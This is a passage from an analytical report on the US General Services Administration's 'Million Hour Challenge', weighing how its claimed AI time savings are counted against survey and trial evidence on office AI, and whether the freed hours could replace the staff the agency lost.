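The June number for automation was the same as the April total, but Lynch now said that GSA had "been able to unlock" those hours. Most of GSA's AI tools for specific tasks were not yet running in March, so the most likely explanation seems to be that Lynch was describing much the same estimate in more confident terms. GSA may instead have put all the April ideas into practice within about two months, or the April total may have included many kinds of work and matched the June number by coincidence.

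According to Nextgov, Lynch also said that regular use of AI by 70% of the workforce "equates to" the 400,000 hours. Seventy percent of GSA's January headcount is about 5,900 people, and the playbook's formula gives 400,000 hours if each of them saves 78 minutes a week. There is no evidence that GSA calculated the total this way. If it did, the total depends on employees' estimates of the time a chatbot saves them, which are much less reliable than a count of completed bot transactions.

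The 500,000 hours from employees' suggestions are probably less certain, because they may include work that GSA had identified but not yet changed. Lynch said employees were "raising their hands" to point out work that made no sense, and quoted them as saying, "We can either eliminate it or we'll have to optimize this."

Employees may also have supplied the numbers. In the playbook's sample survey, GSA asks anyone with an idea to estimate how many hours it would save each year and to explain briefly why. An employee knows the task better than an outside analyst, but may not know how many colleagues do it or who depends on the result. An agency can reject a project for saving too few hours, which gives employees who like their ideas a reason to estimate high. Experts are supposed to review suggestions before GSA approves a project, but it isn't clear how many of the 500,000 hours had passed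 that review.

The size of the figure is another reason for caution, since it is about twice the 240,000 yearly hours that GSA says it eliminated or optimized from FY2019 through FY2025. There could be a good explanation, because an agency that has just lost more than a third of its staff has strong reasons to drop work, and its leaders may now accept cuts that their predecessors refused. But it is easier to collect suggestions worth 500,000 hours in a few months than to carry them out.

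FEDmanager credited AI with these hours too, reporting that employees had found processes GSA could optimize or eliminate "with AI usage". Nextgov's quotation of Lynch doesn't include that condition.

#### The latest total and its value in dollars

GSA's website lists 2.1 million hours saved by more than 200 projects since 2018, only slightly more than the two million GSA had already counted for 2019 through 2025. Adding the 400,000 hours from June to the old total would give at least 2.4 million. GSA may not have revised the figure when it updated the page, or it may count the challenge separately. Most of the challenge's hours may also still have been expected savings, which wouldn't belong in a total of time already saved.

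GSA values the 2.1 million hours at $147 million, or exactly $70 an hour, which supports Coghill's statement that the playbook uses a flat $70 for every hour. At that rate, a year of full-time work comes to $145,600, which is plausible for an experienced federal employee's pay and benefits. But a flat rate gives an assistant's hour of copying data the same value as a lawyer's hour of reviewing a contract. The $147 million is just the number of hours multiplied by $70, so it isn't separate evidence that the projects worked.

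GSA calls the dollar figure "labor value", which is a fair term. The agency hasn't saved that money, because it pays the same salary whether an employee fills in forms or negotiates leases. At $70 an hour, the Million Hour Challenge would be worth $70 million. Taxpayers would save that amount only if GSA employed fewer people or spent less on contractors, and Lynch said that the aim was not to replace people.

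### Annualized and cumulative hours

Even an accurate count could give different totals, depending on whether GSA counts the hours its changes would save in a full year (annualized) or the hours they have saved so far (cumulative).

Suppose the contractor-check bot works as planned and saves 4,000 hours a year. If GSA launches it on April 1, 2026, it adds 4,000 annualized hours and saves 6,000 hours by the end of FY2027, 18 months later. If GSA launches it on July 1, 2027, it still adds 4,000 annualized hours but saves only 1,000 before the fiscal year ends. An agency that counts annualized hours can therefore get full credit for a project it finishes in the last week of the fiscal year.

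The annualized and cumulative methods could give the same total at the end of the challenge. If GSA launched projects at a steady pace for two years and finished with changes worth a million hours a year, employees would also have saved about a million hours by then. Halfway through, though, GSA would have 500,000 annualized hours and only 250,000 cumulative ones. After the deadline, changes worth a million annualized hours would save another million in FY2028 if they lasted, while a cumulative million might include savings that had already stopped.

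The playbook mostly counts hours saved per year. GSA uses annualized hours in its sample project charter and in the example goal quoted earlier, and it reports eliminated and optimized work in hours per year. But it reports automation since 2019 as a cumulative total, and its description of the challenge as shifting a million hours "during FY26 and FY27" also sounds cumulative.

The June figures are strong evidence that the count is annualized. When Lynch claimed 900,000 hours, FY2026 was less than nine months old. For employees to have already saved that much, the projects would together have had to save about 1.3 million hours a year, the full-time work of roughly 600 people, even if they had all started on October 1, 2025. If GSA had launched them gradually, they would have had to reach a rate of about 2.5 million hours a year by June. That is probably more than all the low-value work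 GSA had, judging by the government's earlier survey of federal employees.

A cumulative goal would also be strangely easy to meet if GSA counted the bots it already had. At the rate Ehikian claimed for early 2025, those bots would save 1.2 million hours in two years with no new projects. GSA calls the challenge a "moonshot", so it presumably means new savings. Most likely, GSA wants to have changes in place by the end of FY2027 that would free a million hours a year, and the 900,000 hours in June were estimates of what the changes it had made or found could save.

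Annualized totals include savings that GSA expects in the future, so they need to be corrected when those savings stop. If a bot stops working after three months, its 4,000 hours should come off the total, and so should the hours saved by canceling a report if the office brings it back. Such losses would not be rare, since GSA had already retired about one in six of its bots by the time of the inspector general's security audit. GSA hasn't explained whether it subtracts these losses from the challenge's total.

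No newer total for the challenge was public by early December 2026. Lynch's departure, which Konkel reported on the last day of FY2026, would have been a natural time for a halfway count. GSA probably has more detailed figures than it has released. It lists an internal dashboard that tracks reductions in labor hours and operating costs from EOA projects in its IT office, and another that shows how much each office uses AI. With data like these, GSA could report for each project the hours it expected to save, the hours it measured after launch, and whether the change was still in place a year later.

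## Do time savings from office AI hold up when they are measured?

The time savings hold up only partly. Most people who use AI at work say it saves them time, and randomized trials confirm this for some tasks, such as handling email. On other tasks, AI makes no difference or slows people down. Researchers have mostly found little change in output, hours or pay, though most of their data come from models much weaker than those of late 2026.

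### Three ways to measure a saving

The cheapest way to measure time savings is to ask users. A survey can cover thousands of people and every kind of task, but it relies on their sense of time, which seems to be poor when AI is involved. In an experiment described in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people expected AI to save them about 56 seconds on simple mental tasks, but it saved 7.5 seconds, mainly because working with AI took twice as long as they had predicted. Using AI during the experiment strengthened the belief that it was faster.

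People may overestimate how much time AI saves because they confuse less effort with less time, according to *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026). An employee who lets a chatbot draft a dull email may remember the job as quick because it was easy. The study's tasks took only a minute or two, and participants predicted their times rather than reporting on a week at work, so the size of the error may be different in an office.

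Researchers can measure time savings without guesswork by timing the same tasks with and without the tool, ideally after choosing at random who gets it. But the timing ends when the worker hands in the result. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who use AI to write a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes, while the other skips the check and finishes in six. The second analyst looks far more productive because the timing leaves out any work others must later do to deal with the wrong figures.

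The measured saving also depends on which part of the work researchers time. OpenAI said that AI models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval test about 100 times faster than experts. Lijo notes that GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster once an expert had reviewed each result and redone the failures. That is still a useful time saving of 11% to 28%.

The third method is to look for changes in an organization's output, its employees' hours or their pay. This comes closest to what an agency wants to know, but small savings are hard to detect because many other things affect output. It can also miss improvements in quality, and salaried employees' recorded hours may stay the same even if their work gets easier.

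### What users report

The most recent large survey suggests that a small group of workers gets most of the time savings. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. A third of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who said it saved eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours reported saved. An agency that multiplies an average reported saving by its number of users is therefore relying mostly on estimates from the few users who report the largest savings.

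Average time savings in government trials vary widely. State employees in Pennsylvania saved 95 minutes a day, according to *Pennsylvania's GenAI Pilot* (Government Technology). Australian public servants reported saving an hour a day with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs, according to *Australian government workers save an hour a day* (Global Government Forum, 2024). In the UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, which gave the same product to 20,000 employees in 12 organizations, the average was 26 minutes a day. Copilot seems unlikely to be more than twice as useful to Australian public servants as to British ones, so the gap probably has more to do with who took part and what they were asked.

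The UK government also tried AI coding assistants, and users reported saving 56 minutes a day. Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* reports the evaluators' warning that users may have been too optimistic and may have counted some minutes twice, in overlapping answers about different tasks.

*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), by the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), is more careful than the 20,000-person experiment because it has a comparison group. The department surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 employees without a license, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day.

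The 19-minute figure is the average of DWP's separate estimates for eight tasks, which range from nine minutes saved on meeting summaries to 26 on finding information. Adding the eight estimates together would give more than two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe when only 30% of users said that Copilot saved them over an hour. The study is decent evidence that Copilot saves some time, but it doesn't give a reliable total for a working day.

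The estimate also depends on what DWP adjusted for. It was 11 or 12 minutes after adjusting for grade, age and type of job, and 19 after also adjusting for interest in AI. DWP suggests that people who are keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks to begin with, so the estimate without that adjustment hides part of the benefit. That is plausible, but DWP surveyed users more than four months into the trial, when using Copilot could already have changed their interest in AI. The licenses had gone to volunteers and people their colleagues nominated, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too.

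### What randomized trials found

*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes a small randomized trial in which the Central Bank of Ireland gave 143 employees two timed tasks, one on understanding documents and one on analyzing data. AI helped with the document task. On the data task, employees with AI took about as long as those without it and scored 12% lower on quality. Two tasks can't represent a whole job, but a GSA leasing specialist does both kinds of work, so a single percentage for "time saved by AI" would be misleading there too.

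*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) covers a much larger trial, with 6,000 office workers in several industries. For six months, half of them had an AI tool inside their usual email, document and meeting software. Those who used it spent three fewer hours on email each week, a 25% reduction. Everyone with access, including people who did not use the tool, saved an average of 1.4 hours. Workers also seemed to finish documents somewhat faster.

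The tool mainly affected the parts of their jobs that workers could change on their own, and had little effect on work they had to coordinate with others. This is discouraging for an agency like GSA, where a lease or contract change passes through several people.

Software designed for one job can save a larger share of the time. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), people who used an AI agent to help manage the rules for who may sign in to a computer system needed 43% less time for four tasks than people without it, at the same level of accuracy. The trial did not measure the rest of an administrator's week, but the agent resembles the specialized tools GSA is developing more than a general chatbot does.

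The best-known result in the other direction comes from a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, which found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025. Lijo reanalyzed the 246 tasks in that trial and got a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how he averaged the times. He also calculated that AI could have sped up anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The range is wide because each developer did a given task only once, either with AI or without, so nobody can know how long it would have taken the other way. METR's result is also a poor guide to what programmers can do with today's tools.

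### Output, hours and pay

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, lawyers and office clerks, and linked the answers to official monthly records of hours and pay. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after the tools arrived. By December 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT, chatbots had no measurable effect on hours or earnings, even for people who used them every day. The data ruled out average effects larger than 2%.

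The savings may still have been real. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saving at 3%. Someone who saves 3% of the week and spends it on other work still works a full week for the same pay. The Danish records don't measure individual output, so they can't show whether that person got more done.

Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. Those who had used AI in the past week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8% on average, although about half saved next to nothing. Suh and Oh also asked directly how much people produced compared with before they used AI. The correlation between time saved and extra output was practically zero (0.008), so workers who saved a lot of time didn't report producing more than those who saved little. Workers estimated both numbers themselves,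 and random errors in their estimates would weaken the correlation, so there may be a real link that the survey was too imprecise to detect.

Evidence from the UK supports the same conclusion but is weaker. In late 2024, the Department for Business and Trade gave Copilot to 1,000 employees, about 70% of them volunteers and the rest chosen at random, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*. The department asked them to keep diaries, and 32% responded. It found small time savings, mostly in writing, while scheduling and making images took longer. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that the department found no evidence that the savings had improved productivity. A three-month diary study without a comparison group would probably have missed a modest improvement, so headlines that called the trial a failure overstated the result.

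*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from two government control offices in Brazil that adopted a structured method for working with AI. Average processing time fell from 17.9 to 14.7 days in one and from 34 to 17 days in the other. The offices kept the same staff and didn't produce fewer documents per case. GSA could measure its own projects this way. But the study has no comparison offices, and both offices changed how they worked when they started using AI, so either change could explain the improvement.

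*Generative AI experimentation in government*, an OECD working paper, concludes that few governments systematically measure how well generative AI performs or what effect it has.

### Where the saved time goes

Most users say they spend the time they save on other work. The share was 85% among the Danish chatbot users surveyed by Humlum and Vestergaard, and 89% at DWP. Around 60% of DWP's users used some of the time to improve the quality of their work or to organize and plan. DWP let users choose several answers, so its percentages don't show how many minutes went to each purpose. It didn't check whether the other tasks were more valuable, although some users described finally getting to important projects that had no deadline.

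Some of the time saved becomes slack. Suh and Oh conclude that Korean workers took the gains mainly as "on-the-job leisure", meaning breaks and idle time at work. But in their data, the share of time users spent this way rose by 1.3 percentage points, well under half of the 3.8% they saved, so much of the saving seems to have gone elsewhere. Slack isn't necessarily a waste, either. GSA's building staff described themselves as overworked in August 2026, and less exhausted employees may make fewer mistakes and be less likely to quit.

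Checking the output also takes up some of the time saved, and some of the DWP users interviewed for the evaluation felt that verifying Copilot's work had cancelled out the saving. AI can also create work for other people. The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week* cites an estimate by researchers at Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp that 40% of US workers had received "workslop" in a recent month. This is AI-written material that looks polished but has little substance. The recipient has to work out what it means or redo it, so the sender may honestly report saving half an hour without counting the recipient's extra work.

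AI also creates work. About 8% of Danish chatbot users had new tasks because of it, and the share was roughly 17% where employers promoted chatbots, according to Humlum and Vestergaard. The new tasks included reviewing AI output and writing policies on how to use it. Some people who had never used a chatbot also took on such tasks, and a survey of users would not count the time they spent on them.

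By early 2025, most managers didn't seem to have raised targets to claim the time that AI saved. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,362 public employees in the US, the UK, South Africa and the EU in March 2025 for *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* Among AI users, 79% said that it made them more productive, and only 29% said that it had raised what was expected of them. Respondents came from a paid online survey platform, so the sample probably has too many technology enthusiasts.

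Wilkins (2026) reported in *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day* that heavy AI users spend up to 90 minutes more at work each day. AI may lead people to take on more work, or the busiest people may just use it most.

### How far the findings apply to GSA

GSA's older, rule-based bots are easier to evaluate than its chatbot because they log each transaction and GSA can time employees doing the same task by hand. A chatbot's log shows what employees typed, but not how they would have done the work without the chatbot or how long that would have taken. None of the studies above tested rule-based bots, so their mixed results give no reason to doubt the bots' savings.

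GSA seems to have little evidence of its own on whether chatbots save time. Its evaluators studied a 2024 pilot of Google's Gemini with about 250 employees and interviewed 10 of the most frequent users. They advised GSA to focus on "validating the benefits to users (e.g., time savings)" when it introduced further tools, according to GSA's *Learning about employees' experience and support needs while using AI*. GSA evaluated its own chatbot separately in spring 2025. Users most often named efficiency and time savings as a benefit, but GSA didn't measure them. The typical user had entered six prompts in five weeks.

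In 2026, GSA still had no settled way to calculate the return on investment (ROI) from AI. "The big issue that we're facing is how do we calculate ROI," Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said at a conference, according to FedScoop's *GSA touts federal AI adoption despite unanswered ROI questions*. He added that "we know something is there". Outside research also suggests that AI has some benefit but doesn't settle how much.

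Outside studies can at least show whether GSA's claim is plausible. If its 400,000 hours from automation came from regular AI use, as Lynch's remarks suggested, each user would have to save about 78 minutes a week. The table converts other estimates to the same unit, assuming a 40-hour, five-day week. The Japanese figure is an estimate for users of the government's own AI system and comes from *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied* (2026), a summary by the news aggregator AiSeek.

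| Where | Estimated saving per user | Minutes per week |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania state government | 95 minutes a day | 475 |
| Australian government | One hour a day | 300 |
| UK government | 26 minutes a day | 130 |
| Japanese government | 1.83 hours a week | 110 |
| South Korea, all sectors | 3.8% of working time | 91 |
| GSA, implied | | 78 |
| Denmark, 11 occupations | 3% of working time | 72 |

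GSA's implied figure is modest by comparison, so an honest survey of its employees could easily have produced an estimate of 400,000 hours saved. But the Danish and Korean savings are about the same size, and researchers there found no change in hours or pay and no clear link between time saved and output. A believable number of saved hours is therefore weak evidence that GSA is getting more done.

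Most of these studies used data from 2025 or earlier, so they may considerably understate how much time GSA could now save. A late-2026 model would probably do much better on the Irish bank's data task, and AI agents can complete whole assignments that the assistants in the UK trials could only help with.

Checking time may not shrink as quickly. In a mathematical model of a worker who checks AI drafts sensibly, Lijo finds that checking time falls only with the logarithm of the error rate. If it takes five minutes on average to find an error, an AI system that makes a tenth as many errors saves about 11 or 12 minutes of checking per draft. The worker should stop checking only when errors become very rare. If an error takes ten hours to fix, the threshold is an error rate of about 0.85%, and an agency would need to check about 350 drafts in a row without finding an error to be reasonably sure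 the rate was that low. Real employees may behave differently, but the calculation suggests how much testing GSA should do before it lets people skip the review.

To decide whether a faster but less accurate tool is worthwhile, Lijo also divides the minutes it saves per task by the extra errors it lets through per task. The result is the number of minutes each extra error can take to fix before the tool stops saving time overall. GSA hopes its planned tool for entering contract data will save 36 to 48 minutes per contract. If an undetected error in a contract record takes ten hours to fix, the tool is worth using as long as it adds fewer than six to eight such errors per 100 contracts.

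GSA could test whether the time savings hold up by giving the tool to a randomly chosen half of the employees who enter this data and waiting a few months before giving it to the rest. It would need to time both groups, have someone check a sample of their contracts for errors without knowing who used AI, and compare how long contractors waited.

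## Could one million hours make up for the people who left?

If GSA frees one million hours every year, it will recover about 11% of the working hours it lost when staff left. Many of the freed hours will come from office routines, but GSA is short of people who can manage buildings, run construction projects and negotiate contracts.

GSA's leaders haven't claimed that the plan would replace everyone who left. The agency is now hiring again, but it has announced no other plan of comparable size for doing its old work with fewer people.

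### The arithmetic

GSA pays a full-time employee for 2,080 hours a year, but the employee works about 1,832 of them after annual leave and public holidays, and fewer if they take sick leave. GSA's savings are hours that employees would otherwise have spent on a task, so hours worked are a fairer comparison than hours paid. By that measure, a million hours is the yearly work of about 546 people, compared with 481 by paid hours.

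GAO counted 4,924 fewer GSA employees in January 2026 than in December 2024. The table shows how much of their work time the Million Hour Challenge could replace. The last column applies if the million hours are a two-year total rather than a yearly rate.

| What GSA lost | Hours lost per year | Replaced by 1 million hours a year | Replaced by 500,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agency (4,924 people), paid hours | 10.2 million | 9.8% | 4.9% |
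| Whole agency, hours worked | 9.0 million | 11.1% | 5.5% |
| PBS alone (2,500 people), paid hours | 5.2 million | 19.2% | 9.6% |
| PBS alone, hours worked | 4.6 million | 21.8% | 10.9% |

The PBS rows are generous to the plan because they count every hour GSA frees anywhere in the agency as going to the buildings service. PBS also lost somewhat more than 2,500 people. All the rows are based on GSA freeing a full million hours, although its estimates are probably too high.

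Automating one million hours of work a year would save each of the remaining 8,467 employees about two and a half hours a week. For them to do everything that 13,391 people used to do, the work would have to take 37% less time, but one million hours is about 4% of the time the old workforce spent on it.

Software can save 37% of the time on some tasks. One of the randomized trials described earlier found a saving of 43% on four tasks. Saving that much across a whole agency is much harder. State employees in Pennsylvania reported saving 95 minutes a day, one of the largest savings in any government trial, but that was only about 20% of their time.

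Some of the old work wasn't worth doing, but this comparison counts all of it. In the government's earlier survey, federal employees considered 13.2% of their working time low-value. If GSA had dropped all such work from its 2024 workload, it could have managed with about 1,770 fewer people, a little over a third of the number it lost. To make up for the rest, GSA would have to work faster, lower its standards of service, or stop doing things that its own employees considered worthwhile.

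### Freed time and missing skills

Most of the hours counted under the method come from data entry, reports and compliance checks, but PBS needs help with other work. Its chief of staff, Donna Dix, told employees in spring 2026 that hiring would focus on facilities management, acquisition and project management, according to GlobeSt (2026), citing WIRED. By August, PBS was advertising for construction managers, lease contracting officers and building managers, Government Executive reported.

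Software can do part of each of these jobs. It could record a complaint about a leaking roof, send it to a contractor and send reminders until the contractor sets a date. But somebody still has to look at the roof and check the repair. One tenant agency told GAO that building managers had been critically important for coordinating repairs and representing it in dealings with landlords. An automatic reminder may not get a slow landlord to fix the heating.

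Construction projects need specialists. One tenant agency praised the engineers, architects, fire safety experts and historic preservation experts who supported its projects before 2025. A budget analyst can't use an hour saved by automation to approve a sprinkler design. When an analyst leaves, GSA could hire a fire safety engineer instead of another analyst, but automation would then help fund a new hire rather than remove the need for one.

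In leasing, an AI tool can collect listings, compare rents and draft documents. But two tenant agencies told GAO that regional staff had also built relationships in the local property market, which helped them find opportunities for tenants. The staff who left took some of this local knowledge with them, and much of it was probably never in a database.

Automation helps most when it frees time for employees whose skills are already scarce. A leasing specialist who spends less time on forms can spend more time negotiating, without GSA having to retrain or transfer anyone. Badorrek thought skilled employees might spend up to 40% of their time on lower-level tasks. But even if software took over that much of the work in the region where the leasing workload per employee roughly tripled, the remaining staff would have nearly twice their old workload.

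The best opportunity may be cost estimating, where a shortage of staff delays agencies that want to give up office space. AI could prepare a first estimate from floor plans and the costs of past projects, so one estimator could check several in the time it now takes to produce one. But GSA would need good records, and most of the tenants GAO interviewed said data in a PBS occupancy system were often missing or incorrect.

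Fixing those records would save time at the tenant agencies as well as at GSA. Most of the tenants said they spent extra time tracking down details, such as lease conditions, that should have been easy to find. But the hours tenants save wouldn't count toward GSA's million, so the official count could understate the value of one of the most useful things the agency could do.

### New work from other agencies

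GSA has also taken on more work since the cuts began. In March 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that moved some agencies' purchasing to GSA. The head of GSA's Federal Acquisition Service told employees that they would "do about $400 billion" in procurement management as a result, according to Washington Technology's *GSA to 'quadruple' in size to centralize procurement across the government* (2025).

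Will reported that by November 2026 the service's business was still only a little over $125 billion. The two figures may count different things, but if they are comparable, most of the new work hasn't arrived yet. In that case, comparing the million hours with the old workload makes the plan look better than it should.

Dollars are a poor measure of labor, because a $100 million order doesn't take a thousand times as long as a $100,000 one. Central purchasing should also save effort across the government, since one GSA contract can replace several that agencies negotiated separately. But the other agencies save most of that effort, while GSA has to negotiate and manage the contract.

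GSA's leaders regard this work as permanent. Wakeman (2026), in *GSA’s centralization push is a return to its roots*, reported that in June 2026 the acting acquisition chief defended centralization as a return to the purpose for which the Hoover Commission had proposed the agency 77 years earlier. The Federal Acquisition Service had reorganized that spring to fit the larger role, according to Smith (2026), in *FAS Undergoes Restructuring to Optimize Acquisition Workforce, Advance Procurement Consolidation*.

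Jeffrey Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, said in February 2026 that the agency's acquisition workforce had shrunk by 30% over the past year. The remaining staff also had to learn new rules, because GSA had helped cut the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, by a quarter, or nearly 484 pages. Koses said they were "not there" yet, according to FedScoop's *GSA procurement leader says ‘community readiness’ poses challenge to acquisition overhaul* (2026).

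A shorter rulebook should eventually save time, but it may also make the work harder to automate, at least with ordinary bots, which can't work without a template. Koses described the change as "a move away from templates", which means that contracting officers will have to use more judgment.

### Why the plan could still work

Some of the lost work never needed replacing, such as compiling reports that nobody read. Ehikian, GSA's acting head in 2025, said the agency's AI tools were about "eliminating the drudgery of day-to-day work", not eliminating workers, according to Government Executive (2025). People who do less drudgery may be less likely to quit, which matters to an agency that has just lost so many employees.

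The savings also recur. A change that frees a million hours a year frees five million in five years, with little further effort if GSA just stopped doing the work. This is a good reason to make such changes, but it doesn't close the gap, because the missing employees would have worked about 45 million hours in those five years. GSA would have to keep finding more savings. If every two years it made changes that freed another million hours a year, and none of them lapsed, it would take 18 years to match the nine million hours a year it lost.

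Better AI could shorten that considerably, because language models can do tasks that bots can't, such as comparing bids or drafting contract requirements. Some of GSA's planned tools would do skilled work, such as drawing a first office layout for a tenant. If AI can do a large part of what architects and contracting officers do, GSA could save time on high-value work too, and the old survey of low-value work would no longer limit the possible savings.

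In June 2026, David Shive, GSA's chief innovation officer, said the agency was "50% of the way there" in using AI to help the government's workforce deliver services at scale, and he expected it to reach 90% within a year, Nextgov reported. He didn't say how to measure this, so the percentages reflect his confidence more than measured progress. As an example of a better service, he said Login.gov now confirms a much higher share of users' identities with the help of AI, but Nextgov's account doesn't include the numbers behind that claim.

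GSA could also reduce its workload to match its smaller staff. In early 2025, its leaders wanted to cut the agency's property portfolio in half, according to the Federal News Network story that Lambert excerpted. Cutting the Public Buildings Service (PBS) staff by 45% would make much more sense if it had half as many buildings. But GSA reversed most of its lease terminations and kept nearly all of the space. To return to the 2024 amount of space per employee, PBS would have to give up about 160 million of its 359 million square feet.

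Disposing of buildings may be the most promising way to make the smaller workforce sufficient, and the idea has support outside the administration. The former Public Buildings Service commissioners whom the Government Accountability Office brought together in 2025 wanted the service to identify its core buildings, such as courthouses and border stations, and dispose of the rest. But disposals take a lot of staff time before they save any, and the office that handles them has also shrunk.

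### The loss of expertise

Critics of the cuts mostly object that hours are the wrong way to measure the loss. An experienced contracting officer and a new recruit both work 1,832 hours a year, but the experienced officer may know which contractor's low bid will lead to a dispute.

Max Stier leads the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve the federal government. He said the loss of expertise from departures across all agencies "will take decades to repair", according to FEDmanager's *OPM Reports 317,000 Fed Departures in 2025, DoD Largest Drop in Number*. An anonymous PBS employee told Government Executive that the "brain drain effect" there would last a decade. Neither gave a basis for their estimate. Still, learning how federal leasing works takes years, and there is no obvious way to speed that up much.

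Koses' account deserves more weight because he is a senior GSA official with little reason to exaggerate the damage. According to FedScoop, he said GSA had lost both longtime leaders and entry-level staff, and suggested that losing the entry-level staff might be more worrying. The agency now has to rebuild its "bench", the junior staff who would become its next experts.

Automation could make that harder. New employees often learn by doing routine work, such as searching contractors' records or preparing a simple contract change. If software does most of this work, they will need another way to learn what a normal file looks like and how to tell when something is wrong. GSA could use some of the freed hours for training, but then those hours wouldn't reduce the backlog.

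AI also gives contracting officers more to do. Companies that object to how the government awards a contract can file a formal complaint, called a protest, and Koses mentioned a rise in protests that cite nonexistent cases. A company can now produce a long, plausible complaint in minutes, and the agency has to check every citation. Koses also worried about contracts going to whoever "can write the best prompt". GSA's savings estimates include the time AI saves its own staff, but not the time they spend dealing with other people's use of AI.

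Given these objections, an hour freed by automation is probably worth less to GSA than an hour of the average departed employee's work, because the employee who gains the hour may lack the missing skill. Automation may still be a good idea, since an agency with too few experts has more reason than most to stop wasting their time.

### Hiring again

GSA's hiring is good evidence that its leaders don't expect the freed hours to be enough. PBS withdrew 392 layoff notices in September 2025. Then, on March 30, 2026, two weeks before Lynch presented the Million Hour Challenge, Dix told PBS staff that the service wanted to hire about 400 people within six months, according to Lambert's excerpt.

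The effort grew in August, when Forst called for more hiring and PBS told its employees that it had posted 142 new vacancies. An agency official told Government Executive that the 142 were "just one week's worth of hiring news" and that GSA had approved a few hundred openings in all. These included internal promotions, which fill one job by vacating another.

In November, the Federal Acquisition Service announced the largest hiring goal yet, which Robles reported as 1,000 people, mostly at entry level. The service's new commissioner, Jennifer Hill, wanted to consolidate more purchasing and win more customers, so some of the recruits will presumably handle new work rather than replace people who left.

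It is unclear how many people GSA has hired. GAO counted 232 hires, including temporary ones, from January 2025 to January 10, 2026. GSA has since announced plans and vacancies, but no total. The official who spoke to Government Executive in August said that "many positions have already been filled" and that other candidates had offers or were waiting to start. PBS's six-month hiring period ended in late September, and PBS hasn't said whether it reached its goal of 400.

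The hiring goals for PBS and the acquisition service add up to 1,400 people, more than two and a half times as many as it takes to work a million hours a year. But GSA also has to replace people who resign or retire in the ordinary way. In the 28 weeks before January 10, 2026, 423 employees did so, a rate of nearly 800 a year. If that rate continued and GSA filled all 1,400 jobs within a year, it would have a net gain of about 600 people.

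That is close to what GSA has budgeted for. Its FY2027 request covers just under 9,000 full-time employees, about 530 more than it had in January 2026, if the two numbers are comparable. Even with another million hours a year from the challenge, GSA would recover less than a quarter of the working time it lost. Its leaders are evidently planning for GSA to stay much smaller than it was in 2024. Their plan therefore depends less on the million hours than on whether GSA can do without most of the work done by the employees who left.

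New recruits won't help right away, and the experienced employees GSA can least spare will have to train them. If each of 1,000 entry-level employees needs two hours a week of a colleague's time in the first year, training them will take about 92,000 hours, or nearly a tenth of the Million Hour Challenge. The real number could be higher or lower.

GSA may also find it hard to rehire its former experts. One former PBS employee, who received a layoff notice in 2025, told Government Executive that the remaining staff needed help with "a relentless workload" but that he would never return to federal employment under this administration. He had found a better job. Others may feel differently, since the layoffs had more to do with the administration's goals than with performance, but those whose skills private landlords and builders want have the least need to return.

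### Exit offers to technology staff

While PBS was hiring, GSA invited some of its technologists to leave. On September 23, 2026, Sam Corcos, the acting head of Technology Transformation Services (TTS), emailed several of its employees and gave them two days to submit a résumé for "potential reassignment", according to *Some GSA tech workers may be reassigned, given option to leave agency* (Will, 2026). GSA's human resources office would compare the résumés with open jobs elsewhere in the agency. If none was suitable, employees could be considered for later openings.

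The email also offered deferred resignation and early retirement. Employees had until October 19 to decide. Those who took only early retirement had to leave by October 31, while those who combined the two could stay until the end of the year. GSA said participation was voluntary, and TTS could refuse anyone whose job was needed for a critical duty.

Reassignment fits Lynch's April promise to move people instead of replacing them. If a TTS developer isn't busy and another office needs someone to build its automation, both could benefit. GSA said it wanted to "make the best use of every employee's skill and experience".

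The exit offers are harder to explain. TTS had already lost two-thirds of its staff by October 2025. It runs Login.gov, which the White House budget office had just required agencies across the government to use, and GSA needs developers for its automation. The email offered the same people work elsewhere in GSA, so obsolete jobs don't seem to explain the offers.

Will's report doesn't give the number of employees who received the email, and GSA hasn't announced how many moved to other offices or left.
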